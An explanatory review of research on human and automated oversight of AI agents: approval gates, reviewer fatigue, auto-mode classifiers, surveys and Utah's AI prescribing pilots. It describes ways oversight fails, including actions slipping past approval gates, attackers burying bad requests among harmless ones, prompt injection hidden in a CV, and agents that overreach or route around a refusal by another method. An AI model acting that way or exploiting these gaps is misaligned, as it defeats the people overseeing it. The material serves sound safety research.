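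1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS stores the changes separately but shows the agent its files as if the changes were real.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent cannot commit its own changes.

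Undo cannot reverse the reading of a secret, so when a command tries to open a file that no rule covers, YoloFS holds the request and asks the user, who can also set a standing rule for that location. If the user does not answer in time, YoloFS refuses the request.

Reviewing a command's effects gives the user better information than approving the command in advance. For example, a request to run "make package" looks harmless even if the script behind it deletes the source code, but a list of deleted files would show the damage.

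Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, let the damage happen in 10 projects and asked the user in the other one. With YoloFS, the same agent noticed the damage and reversed it in 8 projects. After the code checker deleted two files, for instance, the agent wrote that this "seems unusual for a linting tool" and went back to the previous snapshot.

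In the other 3 tasks, the agent accepted the damage because it seemed to fit the task. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent took this to be normal. The real files were still safe because the changes were waiting for review, but no users took part in the test, so it is unknown how many would have rejected the changes. The 11 tasks were not randomly selected, and even if they had been, 8 successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 43% to 90%.

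On 112 routine file tasks, the agent succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS, compared with 98% without it, and needed the user's input 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. OpenAI's Codex did about as well by running commands in a restricted environment and asking the user only when a command needed access outside it. In a larger trial, committing more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds.

YoloFS works because a filesystem can keep changes private until someone commits them. Emails and payments usually can't be held back like this unless the business builds a way to do it. YoloFS also relies on other software to resolve conflicts when several agents change the same files, so later work can still be lost.

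### From the laboratory to a working shop

These experiments are good evidence that a failure can happen, and often of why. They are much weaker evidence of how often it happens in a business. For the gap in the approval gate, the two can be separated:

share of approvals bypassed = share with a parallel action × share of those actions that take effect

Khan measured the second share as 100% in each of the three frameworks he tested with live models, and it should be much the same at any company that uses those versions. The first share ranged from zero to 100% depending on the model and the task, so each company has to measure its own. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a month and requests another consequential action in the same step 5% of the time, ten actions a month go out before approval. If Finance would have rejected a tenth of those, about one unwanted action goes out each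 month.

The shop can count parallel requests in its own logs, but the number may differ during an attack or after the model or task changes.

None of the studies compared real organisations with and without these controls, so they do not estimate how much harm the controls prevent. There is especially little evidence on recovery. *Always-On Agents* found that evaluations seldom cover rollback and never measure recovery. It proposes introducing faults, such as a half-finished write or a retry after authority has lapsed, and measuring how often the system recovers, how much it loses and what resources recovery takes.

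A shop can run small tests like these itself with a payment company's test account. Staff could reject a refund while another action is pending, cancel a run with work still in its queue, and restore a price list that a colleague has since edited. They would then check the payment company's records and the price list. They would repeat the tests after each update to the framework, since new versions may fix some of these problems and introduce others.

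## Experiments with people who approve agent actions

Even an approval gate that holds every action depends on the approver's judgment. An approver can approve a bad action or refuse a good one, and a study has to measure both errors, because someone who refuses everything never approves a bad action. Earlier examples assumed that a reviewer misses 20% or 30% of an agent's errors, but people usually missed more in the experiments of 2025 and 2026.

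### Standing rules that lead back to a prompt

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of supervising an agent. The 113 participants were US adults who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel, purchases and personal data. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

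Under per-action approval, people allowed or denied each of the 18 actions. Under automated review, a language model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the person. Under standing rules, people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time per person |
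|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the difference from per-action approval remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing the rules was included.

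People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions triggered prompts, and people approved 133 of them. Another 15 went through under "allow" rules, so 148 overreach actions took effect in total.

That doesn't explain why standing rules did worse than per-action approval, which also leaves every decision to a person. The difference is that people with standing rules approved more of the actions they were asked about.

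| Overreach action | Approved under per-action approval | Approved under automated review | Approved when a standing rule said "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
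| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

If people with standing rules had approved these prompts at the same rates as the per-action group, they would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than that group did. Part of the gap in approval rates is a selection effect, because the last column excludes anyone who chose "never" for a category. But for spending, 31 of 35 people chose "ask". Even if the other four had all refused the lounge pass, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 32% under per-action approval.

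The experiment can't show why they approved more. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since the per-action group answered the most prompts and approved the smallest share of overreach. Perhaps people who have written rules feel protected by them, but that is a guess. Participants reported a high sense of control under all three designs.

The automated review results also depend heavily on human decisions. The model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time.

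Overreach is not always harmful, and many users would welcome a call to confirm their flight. Other approvals are harder to explain because they contradicted what participants had said before the simulation about how an assistant should handle the same actions. People with standing rules approved 24 of the 56 overreach prompts they saw that Yan could match to an earlier answer of "never".

A "never" rule would have helped with private information. It would have blocked only overreach, since both actions in that category were overreach, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't have known this in advance, and "never" rules in other categories blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

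The simulation took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or data. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, but later recruited extra participants for standing rules only. The original randomised sample gave similar results, with gaps of 25 and 19 points, but it included only 16 people with standing rules. Yan also assumed that the system sorts every action into the right category. In a separate test, Yan's classifier let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

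### Showing what an action would complete

People may approve a bad action because the request doesn't show what is wrong with it, as in the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues. The researchers tested whether showing approvers the history behind a request leads to better decisions.

In one experiment, 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media were assigned to four interfaces, 20 to each. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

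| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

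The consequence display adds a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and links it to the recorded events. It doesn't show whether the action breaks the user's instructions, so the approver still has to judge that.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it around the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, the consequence display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with each display. A single sentence may be too short to explain how information passed through several files.

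The small drop in legitimate approvals could matter a great deal at work, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe. Suppose an organisation's approvers see 10,000 requests, of which 100 are unsafe, and behave as the volunteers did. With the consequence display instead of the short description, they would stop about 31 more unsafe actions but also refuse about 580 more legitimate ones. The extra refusals might be worthwhile for large transfers but a nuisance for $40 refunds. The real figures could differ considerably, because approvers who rarely see a bad request may stop looking for one. The researchers also hadn't registered their analysis in advance, and they describe it as exploratory.

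The consequence statements in this experiment were always correct. An approver who trusts the display might do worse with a wrong statement than with none, and Hossain and colleagues identify this as the next thing to test.

They also tried using the monitor behind the display to block actions automatically. In simulated attacks on agents running two small, old models, unsafe actions took effect in 13 of 240 runs, down from 110 without the block. The agents completed 206 of 240 legitimate tasks, down from 214. The volunteers judged different cases, so these results don't show that software does better than people. The results do support the researchers' suggestion to block clear violations automatically and ask a person when the evidence is incomplete.

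### Confidence and missed errors

An approver who feels unsure can ask for help, but people often feel confident when they are wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to check a coding agent's work before handing it over. Each person did six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct; in two, it contained an error that made the supplied checks fail; and in two, it contained an error that the checks missed.

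In the first round, participants fixed the hidden error in 10 of 36 tasks. After seeing their results, they fixed it in 18 of 35 tasks in the second round, though practice may explain part of the improvement. When they left the error in, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 tasks. Time spent was a better sign of success than confidence. People averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on the others. Task difficulty also varied widely, with success rates from 8% to 75%.

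A clearer display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, a system in which a person supervises a web-browsing agent. In one early case, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, but the cart held only two.

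The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

Warnings can have a similar side effect. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people ordinary tasks to do with agents that the researchers had secretly manipulated, for example by hiding an instruction in a job applicant's CV. Few participants noticed. Alerts that interrupted the work seemed to help more than a notice at the start, but most people still missed the problem, and some trusted the agent more because it had shown a warning. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so its exact rates for each kind of warning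 are unreliable.

Human supervision prevents some mistakes. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent avoided some manipulative website designs without consciously recognising them. But they stopped forming their own judgements, which made them more vulnerable to manipulative designs outside the agent's immediate path. The split-screen display also made them divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions.

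### A model of a reviewer who tires

These experiments were short, but a reviewer at work may answer requests all day. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan simulates what might happen if that reviewer gets tired. No human reviewers took part, and a language model labelled the simulation's 125 actions by playing three reviewer personas.

In the model, a guard program gives each action a risk score. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to the reviewer. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of requests so far:

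r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request. By request 45 the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions, and from request 65 onwards only 20%.

A dangerous action can therefore get through because the guard never sent it to the reviewer, or because the reviewer was too tired to notice it. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day and 10 of them are dangerous. If the guard sends the reviewer 40 actions, including nine dangerous ones spread evenly through the queue, the reviewer misses about 0.5 of the nine on average. Including the one the guard didn't send, about 1.5 dangerous actions take effect. If the guard sends all 100, the reviewer misses about 4.4 of the 10 dangerous ones.

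Once the reviewer has started to tire, each extra request makes later mistakes more likely. If p is the chance that the extra action is dangerous and n is the number of dangerous requests still to come, asking about it reduces the expected number of misses only if

p × r(ℓ) > 0.02 × n

For example, if the reviewer is 80% reliable and five dangerous requests are still to come, an extra request helps only if it has more than a 12.5% chance of being dangerous. The rule stops applying once reliability falls to 20%, because it can't fall any further.

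Turan ran the model on his 125 actions, which he had weighted towards difficult cases. With a capacity of 25, the best policy was to ask about 64% of actions, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Asking about every action let 57% through. With a capacity of 50, the best policy was to ask about 72%, which let 22% through, compared with 39% for asking about every action.

An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one bad request among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the guard requested approval for 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard requested approval for only 26%, the attack needed about 100 harmless actions to reach the same success rate.

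Turan notes that the advantage of asking for approval less often follows from the assumed fatigue curve. If reviewers recover during breaks or tire more slowly, asking about every action could be safer. The model also overestimates how well fresh reviewers catch unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers made only 12 decisions each and still approved between 24% and 55% of unsafe requests, depending on the display.

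Records from real reviewers fit the idea of fatigue but don't prove it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The 400 reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. They also wrote fewer comments on the code as they gained experience. Meanwhile, approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved during the seven months studied, in which case approving more of their code was reasonable.

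### Fewer requests

Agents can ask for approval less often if each approval covers more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which people approve a whole plan, a set of file changes or a wider permission. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that approving every action is already becoming hard to sustain, and that several sources recommend matching the kind of oversight to the length and stakes of the task.

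The timing of requests also matters. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Checks at points chosen by a mathematical model reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. This is good evidence for catching errors before the agent builds on them, but the model was designed to save time and could place a check just after an irreversible payment. A shop would have to add a check before the payment itself.

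In Yan's results, standing rules reduced the number of prompts but let more overreach through, so counting prompts alone can mislead. Removing a prompt is useful when a safe rule replaces it, such as a refund cap or a "never" rule. Yan suggests showing people which actions an "ask" rule would send back to them, and offering narrower rules based on their repeated choices. For example, someone who keeps approving messages to one colleague could allow those messages and still be asked about new recipients. Nobody has yet tested whether these changes would block more overreach.

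There is also some evidence that reducing people's exposure to bad requests works better than relying on them to correct mistakes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that operate computers, in which the choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

### Clearer requests

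The best evidence for any of these remedies comes from Hossain and colleagues, whose volunteers approved far fewer unsafe requests when they could see the exact action, the original instructions and the relevant history. But more text doesn't always help. Several practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they skip an agent's displayed reasoning because reading it takes too much time or attention.

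The agent's own explanation may undo the benefit of a trustworthy display. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who believes whatever the agent writes. A card built from the real request helped this approver only after they removed the agent's explanation from beside it. Because the simulated approver followed a fixed rule, the test shows one way the display can fail but doesn't measure how often people would be fooled. At the shop, Finance could see the amount, the charge and the order history first, and open the agent's explanation only if something was unclear.

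### Judgement before the machine's advice

In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing an automated system erodes the skills that oversight requires. They collect remedies from decades of research on automation but don't test them.

One of them, which Ghanem also recommends, is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's. A Finance employee would write down how much the shop owes before seeing that the agent proposes $400. This should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer you see. Mitchell and colleagues base the idea on earlier experiments with AI advice, and they note that people may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. None of the experiments described here tested this method on approvals of agent actions. The method also takes nearly as long as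 doing the job by hand, so it suits a few large refunds better than a long queue of small ones.

### Planted test cases

Ghanem recommends adding requests with known errors to the queue, as do Mitchell and colleagues, so that a manager can measure how often reviewers miss them. The enforcement point must refuse these requests even if the reviewer approves them, or the test will cause the harm it was meant to detect. A handful of tests is not enough, because a reviewer who misses 30% of errors still has a 17% chance of catching five planted errors in a row.

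Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, but the effect may fade quickly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had failed visibly. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, and an overall comparison of hidden errors before and after a visible failure showed no difference. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for any particular testing schedule.

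Telling reviewers what they missed looks more promising, since success rose from 28% to 51% after participants saw their results. But nobody has separated the effect of feedback from that of practice, or checked whether the gain lasts. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the results to judge employees' performance.

### Rotation

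Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals. In their records, the rise in approvals followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which gives some reason to think rotation would help, but they didn't test rotation. It could also replace an expert with a novice. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of hidden errors and beginners only 17%, although the study had just seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

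A long run of approvals is, by itself, weak evidence that a reviewer is careless. If 95% of requests deserve approval, a perfect reviewer has a 36% chance of approving all of the next 20. A manager should therefore re-examine some of the approved requests before deciding that the reviewer has stopped paying attention.

### A second approver

Mitchell and colleagues recommend an additional reviewer for consequential actions, and they recommend that no one who benefits from an approval take part in the decision. None of these experiments tested pairs of approvers, but their results suggest what a second person might add.

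With the consequence display, one volunteer approved 24% of unsafe requests and 86% of legitimate ones. If two such people both had to approve a request and their errors were independent, they would approve 6% of unsafe requests and 74% of legitimate ones. Refusing more legitimate requests may be acceptable for a $20,000 transfer.

Two approvers' errors probably aren't independent, because some requests look fine to almost everyone. The airport call needed approval under 31 people's standing rules, and all 31 approved it, so a second approver would have changed nothing. A second approver is more useful when they look at different evidence from the first. For the $400 refund, one person could read the customer's complaint while the other checks the returned espresso machine.

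## Surveys and records of everyday use

In the experiments, the researchers knew which requests were bad, but nobody has a list of the bad requests at work. Evidence about everyday use therefore comes from surveys, in which people say how they handle agents' requests, and from usage records, which count what they clicked. Most of this evidence concerns programmers, who adopted agents early.

### What developers say they check

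*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The survey asked separately about reviewing the code an agent writes and reviewing the actions it asks to take, such as running a command or reading a file. An action can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not noticeably more careful about approving its actions. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. Chance could easily explain the difference.

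| What developers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| They require approval or a warning before risky actions | 63% |
| They restrict what the agent can access | 53% |
| They often approve at least one type of action without close review | 64% |
| They log or audit the agent's actions | 20% |

Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. One possible explanation is that these developers watch the agent as it works instead of studying each request.

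More encouragingly, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of what changed in a file) were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny. These included destructive commands and changes to live systems. The result fits the experiments in which approvers did better when they could see the exact effect.

Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy an agent got, compared with 2% for differences between activities such as testing and planning. If a company lets individuals set permissions, the limits on its agents may therefore depend mostly on who starts each agent.

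Wu and colleagues also asked what would persuade developers to grant more autonomy. Of 175 usable answers, 66% named more reliable work and 59% named agents that were observable (35%), bounded (34%) or reversible (19%), with some naming more than one. These properties make a standing rule defensible, and it is reassuring that developers named them without a list to choose from. But these are stated preferences, and only a fifth of the sample kept the logs that would make an agent's actions observable afterwards.

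These percentages don't represent developers in general, because Wu and colleagues recruited respondents through LinkedIn posts, referrals and the paid survey site Prolific, and nearly two-thirds lived in the United States. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, bots and people who finished suspiciously fast, which may also have removed some honest answers. The 61% isn't an error rate, because approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can be sensible, and the survey didn't ask which commands people had approved in advance.

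### Why people keep clicking "allow"

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners about their permission decisions and a follow-up survey of 115 more. Some interviewees approved requests because they had seen so many similar ones. One had worried about permissions at first but said that there were too many requests to go through and that after a while "I stopped caring". Another described having three hours to deliver something and reading nothing.

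In the survey, 32% said they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. But the log doesn't show whether a click on "allow" came from trust, boredom or a deadline. A system that learns from past decisions which requests to approve automatically could therefore adopt a standing rule to approve refunds because a Finance employee rushed through 40 of them in the last ten minutes of a shift. The paper recommends that designers not treat repeated approval as a stable preference.

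A refusal can be just as hard to interpret. One interviewee turned down several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued by a different method. He couldn't tell whether the new method respected the limit he had meant to set. The prompt had given him no way to say whether he was refusing one command or the whole approach.

How much attention people say they pay to permissions also depends on the question. Of the 107 respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views about agents may be overrepresented.

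### What usage records show

Records avoid the problem of self-report. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on sessions of the coding agent Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions that had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

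Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to find the setting they wanted. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more relaxed about agents from the start than those who gave up earlier.

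Interruptions are also a poor substitute for approval when an effect can't be undone. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Similarly, 65% of Wu and colleagues' respondents stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Most of these interruptions steer the agent, which works well for unreleased code, but an employee who interrupts the shop's agent after a refund has gone out is too late to stop it.

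Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public interface for developers. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person, and 0.8% (about 8,000 calls) appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. A Claude model assigned these labels from the text of each call. It sometimes labeled calls as involving a person when they didn't, so the true share is probably lower, and it couldn't always distinguish real work from tests. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

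Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them. About half of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any command.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself show carelessness, since most of the requests may well be harmless. Anthropic points out that the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests they do read some requests. However, a plan gives people more to disagree with, and they may reject one because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous. Finding out whether people were reading the prompts required planting bad ones.

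### A second model in place of the prompt

Anthropic's alternative to constant prompts is auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions on the user's behalf. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Actions that only read or search go through without review, as do actions the user has allowed in advance. Auto mode suspends any standing rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
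2. Changes to files inside the project folder also go through, because the user can review them later.
3. The second model examines everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside services. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If that decision is "block", it looks again and reasons at length.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the refusal.
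5. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user. If nobody is there to ask, the run ends.

The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive the tools' output, where an attacker would usually hide instructions. It has more than 20 default rules for what to block, including mass deletion, sending private data outside, switching off logs and releasing software to a live system. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the second model blocked the agent when it chose a role with full administrative control.

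This design assumes that the user has the authority to give the orders. A programmer working on her own project usually does, but the shop's customers don't, so a reviewer at the refund desk would need to check Finance's records instead of the chat.

### Published error rates

Anthropic tested the two stages on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | Quick decision only | Both stages |
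|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | Bad actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Bad actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more bad actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for ordinary mistakes, but also the least certain, because it is based on about nine misses out of 52 and is consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user, for instance, had said "clean up the PR", which doesn't settle whether the agent may overwrite the project's shared history. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an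 outside stress test that found a much higher miss rate.

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human reviewers. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is direct evidence that reviewers get worse as prompts accumulate.

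Anthropic's testers did far worse than Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, who refused between 45% and 76% of unsafe requests. The testers' situation was closer to real work because they didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring, whereas the volunteers knew their task was to judge requests. But the testers worked in a prepared environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at her own computer.

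Adding human review after the second model would have caught few of the commands it missed. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands auto mode caught. Using both would still have missed 110. A tired reviewer clicking through the commands auto mode allows is therefore almost no protection, though a specialist who reviews a few serious actions might do much better.

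Records from real sessions support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, the comparison covers only flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm. If the two groups did different work, or if the safety systems flagged them for different reasons, the reviewer could explain little of the gap.

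The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he points to the 11% it missed and worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. But without auto mode, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the test could hardly show what auto mode's reviewer contributed. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, because attacks succeeded 19% of the time when it had full access and 6% when OpenAI's own automatic review was on.

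Customers' reports can also make a reviewer look more useful than it is. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a team at the payroll company Gusto reports that about 10% of its sessions included a refusal, which the article presents as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But a reviewer that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions would have a 10% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a session with 26 such actions. Somebody would have to read the refusals to find out how many were justified.

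Anthropic, which sells the product, or firms it hired ran all of these tests except the outside stress test, although Anthropic published the unflattering figures. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. For many programmers, another model now normally decides whether to approve an agent's actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

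### What organisations report

Surveys of organisations give less direct evidence of events, because they usually question managers. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said their organisation now lets AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. These could range from closing junk support tickets to changing a live system, so the figure doesn't measure how much authority agents have. Asked a narrower question, about three in ten said they would let an agent change a live system or run a security investigation with nobody checking its work.

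The wording also made a large difference on audit. While 84% of respondents said they could see how AI reaches their data and systems, 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Even the lower figure measures whether they can do this, not whether they do, and it may be too high because many respondents are responsible for the systems in question. None of these figures measures how quickly an organisation could revoke an agent's authority, or whether it has ever tried.

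The article's commentary on the results comes from an executive at Illumio, which sells software that restricts which systems can connect to one another. He argues that companies put off defining what an agent may do because they don't want to disrupt useful work, and then never do it. He may well be right, but his company benefits when readers conclude they need outside limits on their agents. The figures are better evidence of how managers describe their controls than of how well those controls work.

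### Utah's staged grant of prescribing authority

Few organisations publish the steps by which they give an agent more authority. Utah has done so for an AI that prescribes acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI may choose from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

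The agreement has many features of a well-made grant of authority. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months, covers only the services in the company's written proposal, and requires all parties to sign any change to that proposal. The company must monitor the AI and may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. According to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state's AI office can't grant such an agreement without the agency that regulates the profession.

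Each stage supplies different evidence. The table assumes that the physician catches every error and finds none.

| Stage | What a clean record would show | Can the physician stop a bad prescription? |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients, approval beforehand | The error rate is probably below 3% | Yes |
| Patients 101 to 500, review afterwards | The error rate over all 500 is probably below 0.6% | No, only correct it later |
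| After 500, weekly samples | It depends on the size of the sample | No, and most errors go unseen |

The first stage protects patients while the company learns whether a physician agrees with the AI. But if the physician misses half of the errors, finding none in 100 cases is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%. The second stage collects more cases, but some patients may use the wrong treatment before anyone notices. The short list limits the harm from this, which is a large part of why this order of steps is reasonable for acne but would not be for a treatment such as blood thinners.

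Both thresholds are based on the number of patients, not on elapsed time. Acne treatments often take weeks to work, so if 500 people sign up in the first two weeks, the close review will end before anyone knows how the first patients responded to treatment. Follow-up is needed to learn the results, because a physician's agreement with the AI is evidence only about the decision.

Weekly samples can reveal a change in the AI's performance, but slowly. Suppose a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and 1% are wrong. The physician would have an 18% chance of finding an error in any given week, and would find the first after about five and a half weeks on average. A random sample gives an estimate of the overall error rate, but one that favours unusual cases would find rare problems sooner.

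In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician reviews the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and about 10% at random after that. Counting by class prevents the AI from gaining autonomy for rare drugs because of a good record with common ones. In the acne pilot, which counts differently, a treatment that suits one patient in 20 would come up only about five times in the first 100.

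Physicians have disputed the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answers a letter signed by 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board. The health-law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the incidents so far posed at most a minor-to-moderate risk to patients, based on a comparison of the AI's decisions with those of the supervising clinicians. Once clinicians see only a tenth of the renewals, that comparison will be possible only for that tenth.

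## Incident reports and security advisories

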